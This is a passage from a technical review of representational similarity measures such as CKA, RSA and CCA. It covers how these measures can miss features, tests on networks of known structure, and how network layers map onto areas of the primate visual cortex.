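There is some evidence that ordinary training produces misleading scores. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

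Cloos and colleagues' formula implies that, if each feature occupied one component, replacing the hard feature with noise would lower CKA by at most about 0.01. A similarity map would barely change, even though the network could no longer do half of its task.

This bias also affected comparisons between networks. Under RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features.

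This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. Networks can also represent a nonlinear feature in more ways than a linear one, so separately trained networks can compute the same thing with less similar activations. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

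These scores are more incomplete than false, because the easy feature does influence the output, and networks that share it do have part of their computation in common. But the scores don't summarize everything the networks compute.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) cites another case, from research on networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically, again in networks that nobody had trained to produce a particular score.

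Ordinary training, however, may leave much less freedom than deliberate manipulation does. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to errors in the weights restricts the possible distance tables in simple linear networks. Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. It proves that a system can carry out any computation on unreadable representations, but it is too slow for many practical uses. Similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler representations, which could be why separately trained systems so often resemble each other. Less reassuringly, the resemblance may lie mainly in the easiest features.

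Most of the failures after ordinary training occurred in comparisons between networks, or between the same network at different times. They make it likely that some maps of layers within a network also hide important changes, but researchers can't use them to tell how often a visible boundary is wrong. To measure that, researchers need networks whose processing steps they already know.

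## Tests on networks whose structure is known

To test a similarity measure, researchers need representations whose relative similarity they already know. They might train two networks that differ only in their random initialization, or delete a known part of a representation, and then check whether the measure ranks the similarities as expected. The test is only as reliable as the assumption behind the expected ranking, and most of the assumptions used so far concern depth or whole networks rather than processing stages.

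### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network from different random starts. For every layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in each of the others, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same position in their networks. They compared nine layers per network, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German. Guessing would succeed about 8% of the time in that test.

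| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers (residual stream) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| CCA (squared correlations) | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| CCA (plain correlations) | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activations. The CCA measures failed on the convolutional networks but beat linear CKA in the transformers' residual stream. The recording point also mattered, with linear CKA reaching 95.6% and ordinary CCA 87.8% just after a step that rescales each channel. Many proposed stages in language models come from residual streams, where CKA has performed less well.

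Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, ran a similar test with versions of RSA that discard part of the distance information. Each version has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and changes every distance d between two inputs as follows:

d′ = 0 if d < l

d′ = (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u

d′ = 1 if d > u

When the two limits are close together, the table records little more than which inputs are neighbours. Lin trained ten copies of a convolutional network, held out each copy in turn, and used the other nine to identify its ten layers. Tables that kept mainly the neighbour relations identified layers about as well as those that kept more of the distances. Layers at different depths evidently still differ after much of the distance information is removed, so CKA's success does not depend on one particular way of weighting distances.

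Success at this task shows that a measure is sensitive to depth, but a measure can also succeed on networks that have no boundaries between stages. Suppose the score between layer i of one network and layer j of another is 0.9 − 0.01|i − j|. Every layer's best match is its counterpart, so the accuracy is 100%, but similarity falls by the same amount with each additional layer of distance, so the scores show no boundaries.

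A network with perfect stages could even fail a test that requires matching individual layers. Suppose 12 layers form three stages of four, and the representation changes only between stages. A similarity map would correctly show three sharp squares, one for each stage. But each layer would match all four layers of the corresponding stage equally well, so choosing among them at random would give an accuracy of only 25%.

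### How much a measure can miss

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, graded measures on sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive measure reacts when a representation loses something important, and a specific one does not react to unimportant changes.

One test treated a new random start as an unimportant change. It compared pairs of BERT language models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons, that differed only in their random start. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. CKA was less affected by the random start, and placed layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Under Procrustes distance, layers had to be four or five apart before the difference in depth outweighed the difference in random start.

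To test sensitivity, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until a measure showed a larger difference than a new random start produces. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The classifier's accuracy, called probing accuracy, was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for chance.

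| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. Some insensitivity was predictable because large components dominate CKA, but the probing results show that the deleted components contained usable information about sentiment. The detection thresholds are less relevant to a map of a single network, where a change doesn't have to exceed the difference between random starts. A small drop in CKA might still be visible in such a map, but a researcher would have no obvious reason to consider it important.

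Ding and colleagues then generalized these two tests. They collected many representations and used the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they calculated its distance from the reference and how much lower its accuracy was. A good measure should rank the representations by distance in roughly the same order as by difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of their comparisons, where 1 is a perfect match.

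| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start (BERT) | Probing, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Layer and random start (ResNet) | Probing, 100 image classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | not computed |
| Deleted components and random start (BERT) | Probing, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning (BERT) | Unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
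| Random starts of both training phases (BERT) | Unfamiliar problems with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA did best when the layer varied, with a correlation of 0.905, and worst when components were deleted. Probing accuracy in BERT changes a lot with depth, so any measure that also changes steadily with depth will get a high correlation. The 0.905 is therefore not strong evidence that similarity tracks function from layer to layer. To support a claim about stages, the test would also have to check whether similarity and probing accuracy change abruptly at the same layer, and it doesn't.

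The last two rows concern whole models that perform about equally well on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones. The measures detected some of these differences in one case and almost none in the other. Two models can therefore have similar representations on ordinary text and still behave differently on harder text.

### Benchmarks with many measures

When a study compares only a few measures on a few tasks, a measure may do well by luck. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 24 measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

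Two of the tests use models that differ only in their random initialization. They check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or disagree more often on individual predictions. Three other tests use groups of models trained on data altered in different ways. Some models were trained on random labels, some on data with an added feature that revealed the correct label, and some on distorted copies of the inputs. A measure does well if it rates two models from the same group as more alike than two from different groups.

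No measure performed best throughout. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which is based on how much two representations agree about each input's nearest neighbours, ranked first for vision. Results also varied from test to test. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with features that revealed the label to different degrees, CKA separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. In the corresponding test on BERT, it scored 0.38, and the best measures reached only 0.64.

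These five tests use only the last hidden layer, so they provide little evidence of how a measure behaves across a network. The sixth test, layer monotonicity, compares layers within one network. It requires that a pair of layers be no more alike than any pair between them. For example, layers 2 and 9 should be no more alike than layers 4 and 7. Klabunde and colleagues also calculate how closely similarity follows the distance between layers. In a ResNet-18, this correlation was 0.97 for RSA, 0.87 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.11 for PWCCA. In BERT, all four correlations were at least 0.96.

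A high correlation here could count against a measure's ability to find stages. If a real boundary lies between layers 4 and 5, layers 1 and 4 should be more alike than layers 4 and 5, even though they are further apart, and a measure that correctly showed this would score lower. The requirement about pairs inside other pairs avoids this problem because it never compares layers 1 and 4 with layers 4 and 5. However, a smooth gradient and a set of sharp blocks can both satisfy it, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

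Other researchers have tested whether measures recover known groups of models. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. They scored each measure by how well it separated the families:

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances)

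A d′ of 3 means the two averages are three typical standard deviations apart. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether models with similar representations behave alike. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, mostly using the layer just before the output, and correlated the similarity of the models' representations with the similarity of their predictions and errors.

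| Measure | Separation of families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 0.66 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| CCA | 1.55 (PWCCA), 1.02 (SVCCA) | 0.22 |

Both studies favour measures that preserve the distances between inputs over regression and CCA, which allow much more flexible matches. Bo and colleagues note that regression can predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's, so a high regression score doesn't imply that two networks have learned the same thing.

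The two studies reach different conclusions about the best measure, partly because they define the right answer differently. Convolutional networks and transformers barely differed in the behavioural comparisons, where even the measure that separated them best had an average d′ of only 0.61. A representational measure that separates architectures very clearly may therefore be responding to differences that have little effect on what the models do.

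Wu and colleagues also combined seven measures into one. Their method turns each measure's scores into a network of links between models, then repeatedly strengthens the links that appear in several of these networks. The combined score reached a d′ of 12.42, about three times the best single result. It also placed ResNets trained without labels closer to transformers trained without labels than to ordinary ResNets, so architecture was not always the strongest influence.

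This method pulls near neighbours together, so applying it to the layers of one network might give a clearer map, but it might also turn a smooth gradient into blocks. Researchers would first need to test it on a network whose layers are known to change smoothly.

### Identifying an architecture

Researchers often use similarity scores to decide which artificial network best resembles the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this approach in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They used each of six image classifiers in turn as this target and checked whether the best match was another network of the same design. The classifiers were three convolutional networks, a transformer, an MLP-Mixer, and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into earlier processing.

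The conditions were much easier than in neuroscience. The correct design was always among the candidates, the recordings had no noise, and the researchers sampled 3,000 neurons per layer. In most cases the matching network had the same design but a different random initialization, though for MLP-Mixer it had the same weights.

With linear regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S, which is recurrent, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18. A researcher who did not know ResNet18's architecture might have wrongly concluded that it has recurrent connections.

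CKA ranked the correct design first for the targets tested, though some rivals scored nearly as high, even when the target was MLP-Mixer and its match had identical weights. The margins became much clearer when the researchers used every neuron in the target. Han and colleagues measured the margin with an identifiability index:

(score of the correct design − average score of the others) / (sum of the two)

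If the correct design scores 0.90 and the others average 0.80, the index is 0.10/1.70, or about 0.06. The index was higher for photographs and images of synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. The texture and noise set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so the small sample may explain part of the difference. Either way, the choice of images affects how well CKA can tell two networks apart. The index also tended to rise with depth, so early layers were the hardest to identify.

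The researchers then removed the target's exact design from the candidates and tried to identify only the target's general type. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. Under CKA, the average scores of the two types did not differ significantly for one layer of VGG13, seven layers of ResNet34 and seven layers of the transformer ViT-L/16. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks from the two types overlapped.

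Convolution combines nearby parts of an image using fixed weights, while attention can combine distant parts and computes its weights from the input. If CKA often fails to distinguish networks built from such different operations, similar scores for two layers are weak evidence that the layers perform the same operation.

### Transformers and a known algorithm

A more direct test would use a network whose sequence of computational steps is known. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close by training transformers on artificial languages for which they can write down the best possible method of predicting the next token.

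Each sentence starts from a hidden symbol, which a grammar rule expands into two symbols. Each of these expands into another two, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. Two languages share the rules near the top of the resulting tree but have different rules and symbols lower down, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract structure but different words.

The best method is an algorithm called belief propagation. It begins with the visible tokens and works upward, calculating how compatible each possible hidden symbol is with them. If b is a possible parent and a₁ and a₂ are possible children, the belief in b is

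u(b) = Σ u₁(a₁) · u₂(a₂)

where the sum covers every pair of children that b can produce, and u₁ and u₂ are the beliefs about the children. The algorithm then works back down the tree to the next token, narrowing the possibilities at each level. For a tree with four levels, this takes three steps up and four down.

The researchers constructed a theoretical network with seven layers, one for each step of the algorithm, and compared it with trained eight-layer transformers. They used linear regression to try to predict each layer of the theoretical network from each layer of a transformer. The layers matched in roughly the expected order, which suggests that the transformers calculate something close to the algorithm's intermediate results. This match is weaker evidence that they follow the algorithm itself, because a later layer may not use everything that regression can extract from an earlier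 one.

The match improved when the theoretical network kept old results after the algorithm had finished with them, halving their strength at each layer. Doshi and colleagues attribute this persistence to residual connections, which prevent a transformer from discarding old information immediately. So even when a computation has a clear last step, its result can remain in the representations and blur the boundary between stages.

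Similarity scores did reveal something about the algorithm. The researchers used a measure called information imbalance rather than CKA. It finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in language A, then checks how close the translations of those two sentences are in language B:

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ r

Here N is the number of sentences, and r is the neighbour's rank in language B, where the closest sentence has rank 1. The result is near 0 if the two languages arrange the sentences the same way and about 1 if the arrangements are unrelated.

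Translations were dissimilar in the early layers, most alike in the middle, and dissimilar again near the output. The theoretical network had the same pattern because its middle steps process the part of the tree that the languages share. Shao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in similarity for translated questions in Llama and Qwen2, and inferred three stages. In the artificial languages, a seven-step algorithm that goes up a tree and back down produces the same curve. The curve shows roughly where the algorithm turns around, but a researcher could not use it to count the steps or find where a separate middle stage begins and ends.

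The position of the peak also helped distinguish two algorithms. When the training data never mixed the languages within a sentence, similarity peaked just before the output, and the transformers' similarity profile fitted a shortcut that does all the downward work in one final step. When the researchers replaced 10% of the lower branches with the other language's version, the peak moved to the middle, as expected from the full algorithm. This is good evidence that a similarity profile can help choose between specific hypotheses. The researchers could interpret the peak because they had worked out beforehand what each algorithm would produce.

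Transformers with more layers than the algorithm has steps had a similar profile, stretched over the available depth. Kornblith and colleagues saw something comparable in image classifiers. When they made networks deeper, the new layers appeared, judging by CKA, to fit between the old ones. This is a reason to compare networks by relative depth, but it also makes it less certain that a boundary falls at a particular layer. If seven steps spread evenly over eight layers, the upward part ends after 3.4 layers, partway through layer 4. With 28 layers, each step has four layers available. A network might do nearly all of a step's work in one of them, or a quarter of it in each, in which case no single layer would mark the end of the step.

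Looking at what each layer adds may show the steps more clearly. Doshi and colleagues used linear regression to predict each layer from the one before, then kept only the remainder that the regression could not predict. In the first half of the artificial-language transformers, this remainder was more alike across translations than the full representations were. The same was true across most layers of two pretrained language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. But in the later layers of the artificial-language models, subtracting the predictable part removed shared information that the network was still carrying forward, which made translations look less alike. The method is promising for finding where new information appears, but it can hide information that later layers still depend on.

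### A test with planted boundaries

None of these tests includes a network with planted stage boundaries for a similarity map to recover. The closest is Kornblith and colleagues' map of a 62-layer ResNet, whose design divides the layers into groups that process the image at different resolutions. Layers were more similar within groups than between them, so the map reflected a known division. But changing the resolution also changes the format of the activations, so CKA could fall across the boundary even if the layers on both sides did the same kind of work.

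Researchers could create a network with known boundaries by training three small networks separately and joining them into one with 24 layers. For example, the first could read two handwritten digits, the second could add them, and the third could write the sum as a word. The researchers could then confirm by intervention that each part depends on the one before. Someone who did not know where the joins were would have to find them from the similarity map. If a guess within one layer of a join counted as correct, a single random guess would find a particular join about 13% of the time, because three of the 23 possible positions would count.

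The test would also need networks of the same size without joins, to measure how often the method finds boundaries that do not exist. Some of the planted steps should add only a small component to the representation, because CKA is most likely to miss those. Researchers could then train the joined network as a whole and repeat the interventions. If the computation spread across the old joins, as the steps of belief propagation seem to spread across a deep transformer, a good map should lose its sharp boundaries.

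## Matching network layers to areas of the visual cortex

The visual cortex offers an independent check on a network's proposed stages, because anatomists identified and ordered its areas without reference to artificial networks. Most comparisons concern the ventral stream, a chain of areas associated with object recognition that runs from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as edges, in a small part of the visual field. Neurons further along respond to more complex shapes across larger parts of the field. If a network's early layers resemble V1 and its late layers resemble IT, the two systems may go through the same stages.

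### The anatomical hierarchy

*Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (Felleman and Van Essen, 1991) compiled 305 reported connections among 32 visual areas in macaques and used them to arrange the areas in ten levels. The cortex has six layers of cells, which are unrelated to the layers of an artificial network. A connection between two areas counts as forward if it starts mostly in the upper layers and ends in the fourth, and as backward if it starts mostly in the deep layers and ends outside the fourth. The best ordering has as many forward connections as possible pointing up and as many backward ones as possible pointing down. About 10% of the pathways and relationships did not fit cleanly.

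Many orderings fit these rules equally well. Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996) generated 150,000 of them by computer in *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*. According to *Combining Structural Connectivity and Response Latencies* (Capalbo, Postma and Goebel, 2008), every one broke fewer rules than the original ordering, and only two of the 30 areas considered had the same level in all of them. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) name V1 and V2 as the only areas with a fixed level in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*.

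This indeterminacy affects the ventral stream less than the full diagram, because an area can change level and still come after V2. *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* cites the view that the anatomical order is clear as far as V4 and less clear beyond it. The order of the early areas is therefore fairly secure, but the wiring does not determine how many levels there are, so researchers can't use it to decide how many stages to look for in a network.

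The response times of visual areas fit their assigned levels poorly. In the original scheme, V1 and the middle temporal area (MT) are four levels apart, yet Capalbo and colleagues cite recordings in which they begin to respond only 5 milliseconds apart. V1 and V2 are one level apart but differ by 18 milliseconds. Capalbo and colleagues found far fewer possible orderings when they required wiring diagrams to fit both the anatomy and the timing, but they had to add direct routes from beneath the cortex to several areas. Hilgetag and Goulas report that the smallest number of connections between the retina and an area predicts the area's response time much better than its level does.

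### Matching layers in space and time

In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) used a network to predict one person's brain responses to greyscale photographs. The responses came from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The eight-layer network had learned to sort about 1.2 million images into 1,000 categories.

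The researchers used 1,750 photographs to fit a separate linear regression from each network layer to each of 25,915 voxels. They assigned each voxel to the layer that predicted it with the lowest error on held-out photographs, and kept the 13% of voxels that they could predict significantly better than chance. They then tested the predictions on 120 new photographs. LOC, the last area in the table, is an object-responsive region that they place in the posterior part of IT.

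| Area | Average assigned layer | Correlation between predicted and measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

A shared hierarchy would produce exactly this order. Güçlü and van Gerven also found that voxels assigned to successive layers were more closely related than other voxels, and inferred that information flows mainly between neighbouring areas. This inference is weaker because they calculated the relationships from predicted responses. Neighbouring layers of a network tend to be alike, so predictions made from them will tend to be alike too, regardless of how information flows in the brain.

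In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) studied the timing of brain activity as well as its location. They showed 15 people 118 photographs of objects and recorded their brain activity with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields every millisecond. They then used RSA to compare the recordings with each layer of an eight-layer object classifier, across all 6,903 pairs of photographs.

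In the fMRI data, the early layers matched only the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, and the later layers also matched regions further forward. In the MEG data, similarity to the brain peaked later for deeper layers, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and peak time (p = 0.0007). The correlation was 0.44 for a network trained to classify scenes, close to zero for networks trained with random labels, and −0.6 for an untrained network. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the positive correlation.

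However, a later signal need not come from a later area. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* points out that response times overlap widely between areas, and that the same neurons seem to carry more abstract information over time after an image appears. A deep layer could therefore match a late MEG signal from an early area that is still refining its response. The deeper layers also matched the dorsal stream, a separate pathway into the parietal lobe. Cichy and colleagues take this as evidence that the dorsal stream represents objects too, but it also means that an ordered match does not identify which pathway's stages the network might share.

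### Two gradients without stages

Network layers can match visual areas in order as long as both systems change in the same direction. Hilgetag and Goulas distinguish hierarchy as a sequence of connections from hierarchy as a gradient, in which some property changes steadily across the cortex. If features grow steadily more complex in both systems, for example, early layers could match early areas even if neither system had distinct stages.

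Suppose complexity rises smoothly from 1 to 8 along a strip of cortex, and the layers of an eight-layer network have complexities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. Each point on the strip best matches the layer closest to it in complexity. If a researcher divides the strip into four equal regions, the average matching layers are 1.9, 3.6, 5.4 and 7.1. The averages increase from each region to the next even though the borders between regions are arbitrary.

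Güçlü and van Gerven measured two such gradients in their network. From layer to layer, the features covered larger regions of the image and became more complex. The researchers estimated complexity from the compressed file size of pictures of the features. They describe their result as a gradient, but they also take it as strong evidence that the ventral stream is a hierarchical system.

Cichy and colleagues' untrained network helps narrow down the explanation. In a convolutional network, the region of the image that can affect a neuron grows with depth even before training. If that growth were enough, the untrained network's layers should have matched the brain in the right order in time, but the order was reversed. An increase in the complexity of learned features across layers remains a possible explanation, because training creates it.

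Researchers looking for evidence of stages would have to examine the borders between areas. If V2 and V4 carry out distinct steps that correspond to different layers, the best-matching layer should change little within each area and change abruptly at the border between them. Researchers cannot detect that abrupt change from an average for each area. Another test is whether the match remains when a different model replaces the trained network, and later studies have tried several forms of this test.

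A visual area may also correspond to a mixture of layers rather than a single one. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study of many architectures, found that all of them matched human IT equally well after training and fitting. The same networks could match V1 when the fit gave more weight to earlier layers. If a weighted mixture of layers matches an area best, the best single layer is weak evidence of where an equivalent stage begins or ends.

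Network layers can also follow the order of visual areas even when they match those areas poorly. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* (Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe, 2023) reviews a study in which the lower layers of several networks fully captured the representations in early visual areas. None of the 14 networks tested fully captured the representations of real-world objects in higher areas.

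### The brain hierarchy score

In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) used a single number to measure how well the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual regions. They used fMRI recordings of three people who had viewed 1,250 photographs, and numbered five regions from 1 to 5: V1, V2, V3, V4 and a combined higher visual region. For each unit in a network, they found the region whose voxels best predicted the unit's activation. The score is the rank correlation, across units, between a unit's layer number and the number of its best region.

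They also calculated the score in the opposite direction, by finding the layer that best predicted each voxel, and averaged the two scores. To compare networks of different depths, they used the first layer, the last layer and three randomly chosen layers in between, and repeated the random choice 10,000 times.

The score is higher for gradual change than for sharp stages. Suppose all five layers have the same number of units. If each successive layer matches the next region in the sequence, the score is 1. If the first two layers match V1 and the last three match the higher visual region, the score is only 0.87, although this network has a much sharper boundary.

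Among 29 image classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.73. AlexNet, an early eight-layer network with an accuracy of 57%, scored 0.42. ResNet-152-v2, with an accuracy of 78%, scored 0.14. Predicting one person's voxels from another's gave a score of 0.59, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

Nonaka and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. Networks with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, had much higher scores than networks without them. Skip connections, such as the residual connections in ResNets, may bring V1-like features into late layers. Branches that process the same input at several scales may put features typical of different brain areas into the same layer. The researchers conclude that a single forward path with broad integration across the image is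 critical for a brain-like hierarchy.

They tested this by changing one feature of a network at a time. The score rose when they widened the region from which the last convolutional layer received input. Adding skip connections or branches to AlexNet lowered it slightly. Adding two fully connected layers raised it from 0.38 to 0.41 in a ResNet-based network and from 0.39 to 0.41 in an Inception-based one. These experiments show that architecture affects the score, but most of the effects are small compared with the differences among the 29 networks.

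Some results do not fit the explanation well. CORnet-S has a skip connection, recurrent connections, no fully connected layers and an accuracy of 75%, yet it scored 0.41, almost the same as AlexNet. Across the 29 networks, deeper ones tended to score lower, but when the researchers made one network deeper by inserting convolutional layers, its score tended to rise. Comparing existing networks therefore mixes the effect of depth with the effects of other differences.

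A smooth ordering of the cortex is not enough to produce a high score. The ordering must also involve something that the network and the brain have in common. When Nonaka and colleagues divided the visual cortex along a gradient based on how activity in different regions varies together at rest, the average score fell to 0.04 or less.

Han and colleagues object to using such scores to infer the brain's architecture, citing Nonaka and colleagues' study as an example. They contrast it with an earlier study that argued for recurrent connections in the ventral stream, partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better. So similar evidence has supported both a simple forward path and a recurrent one.

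One study compared networks with macaque recordings and found that very different architectures predicted V2, V4 and IT almost equally well, with standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.023 between networks. AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet, so regression scores may have little room left to separate better models from worse ones. The same study also tested known networks in place of the brain and found that the best match can have the wrong architecture.

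Han and colleagues tested regression and CKA, but not the brain hierarchy score. Because that score uses the order of all the layers, it might identify an architecture more reliably than a comparison of one layer with one area. Researchers could check this by using it to repeat the experiment with known networks. Han and colleagues suggest testing for broad integration across the image more directly, by measuring whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing.

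### Noise shared between areas

When researchers compare brain areas with each other, as they compare layers in a similarity map, some of the similarity can come from activity unrelated to the images. Henriksson, Khaligh-Razavi and colleagues (2015), in *Visual representations are dominated by intrinsic fluctuations correlated between areas*, used fMRI to compare the distance tables of several human visual areas. The tables were very similar when estimated from the same presentations of the images, and quite distinct when estimated from separate presentations for each area. They traced the extra similarity to simultaneous fluctuations in average activity across the visual cortex.

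For example, suppose half the variance in each area's distance table comes from the images and half from these fluctuations. If the image-driven parts correlate at 0.2 and the fluctuations are identical, the tables correlate at 0.6. With separate presentations, the fluctuations are independent and the tables correlate at 0.1. Separate presentations remove the inflation, but the noise still lowers the correlation below 0.2.

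In Henriksson and colleagues' data, the shared fluctuations had hidden a real functional difference between early and late areas. Once they were removed, a model made of edge-like filters explained the distances in V1 to V3, while a model that only distinguished animate from inanimate things explained those in the lateral occipital cortex.

An artificial network does not share the brain's fluctuations, so they do not directly inflate its similarity to a brain area. But these fluctuations can make evidence from several areas less independent. If a fluctuation happens to make V2's distances more like those of layer 3, it may do the same to V4's distances.

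Separate presentations do not remove every unwanted similarity. *Caveats and Nuances of Model-Based and Model-Free Representational Connectivity Analysis* gives the example of V2 and IT, which may both respond to how fine the detail in an image is because both receive information from V1. Two areas can therefore have similar distance tables even if only one of them represents the feature the researcher is interested in.

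### Which distance matters

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić raises a more basic problem with comparisons based on RSA. A network can explain how the brain recognises objects only if its parts correspond to parts of the brain's mechanism that matter for recognition. But RSA can use different distance measures, and Grujičić argues that each one picks out a different mechanism.

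Suppose a cat produces responses of 1, 2 and 3 in three voxels, and a cup produces 2, 4 and 6. The correlation between the two patterns is 1, so a distance defined as 1 minus the correlation is zero. The straight-line distance is √14, or about 3.7. Later neurons can tell the cat from the cup if they use the overall strength of the response, but not if they use only the relative pattern. Choosing a distance therefore assumes something about what later neurons use, and Grujičić says researchers rarely test that assumption.

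The choice of distance measure affected a study of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. The researchers showed people faces at five angles and considered whether neurons there each prefer one angle or respond similarly to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees to the left and right. The results favoured one preferred angle when the researchers used correlation distance, but did not distinguish between the hypotheses when they used straight-line distance. Grujičić concludes that, without evidence about which distance is relevant to recognition, a match under RSA does not establish that a network has the brain's mechanism.

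The best reply is that different distances can describe different properties of one mechanism. The same neurons have a response strength and a response pattern, and a later area might use both. In the face study, one distance favoured a hypothesis and the other was uninformative, so they did not support opposite conclusions. Researchers can also test which distance is relevant. Grujičić proposes checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar errors, and Bo and colleagues ran a version of this test by comparing representations with behaviour.

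*Measures of Neural Similarity* applies a related test to brain data. It checks which measures give high similarity to stimuli that a classifier confuses when decoding brain activity. Some measures did better than others. Their relative performance was similar across brain regions within each of two studies, but negatively correlated between the studies. Evidence can therefore favour one measure over another, but the result for one task may not hold for another.

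Such a classifier may also rely on differences in activity that later brain areas ignore. Grujičić regards intervening on the neurons as the gold standard. If researchers could raise the overall strength of a population's response without changing its pattern, and this changed what the animal recognised, that would be evidence that strength matters.

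## Replacing and retraining models to test the visual hierarchy

Researchers can rarely control a large population of neurons precisely enough for the experiment Grujičić proposes, but they can intervene on the network they compare with the brain. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, replaced the activations of one network layer with recorded brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise what the person or monkey had seen. If V1 does the same job as an early layer, the network should still recognise the image when V1 activity replaces that layer's activations.

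### Driving a network with brain activity

They used VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g′ the part after it, so the network's output for an image x is g′(g(x)). If r is the brain activity of someone looking at x, the first step is to find a matrix W that translates it into the layer's activations:

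Wr ≈ g(x)

The rest of the network then runs on the translated activity alone, and its output is g′(Wr). Sexton and Love fitted W on seven-eighths of the images and tested it on the remaining eighth, repeating this until they had tested every image.

Two of Sexton and Love's datasets came from human fMRI. One had 1,916 photographs from 958 classes, and the other had 1,200 photographs from 150 classes. For these, they based the score on how well the network's output separated each pair of classes. The third dataset contained recordings from V4 and IT neurons in two macaques that had seen 3,200 images. Those images did not fit VGG-16's classes well, so they instead measured how closely the output matched the network's normal output for the same image.

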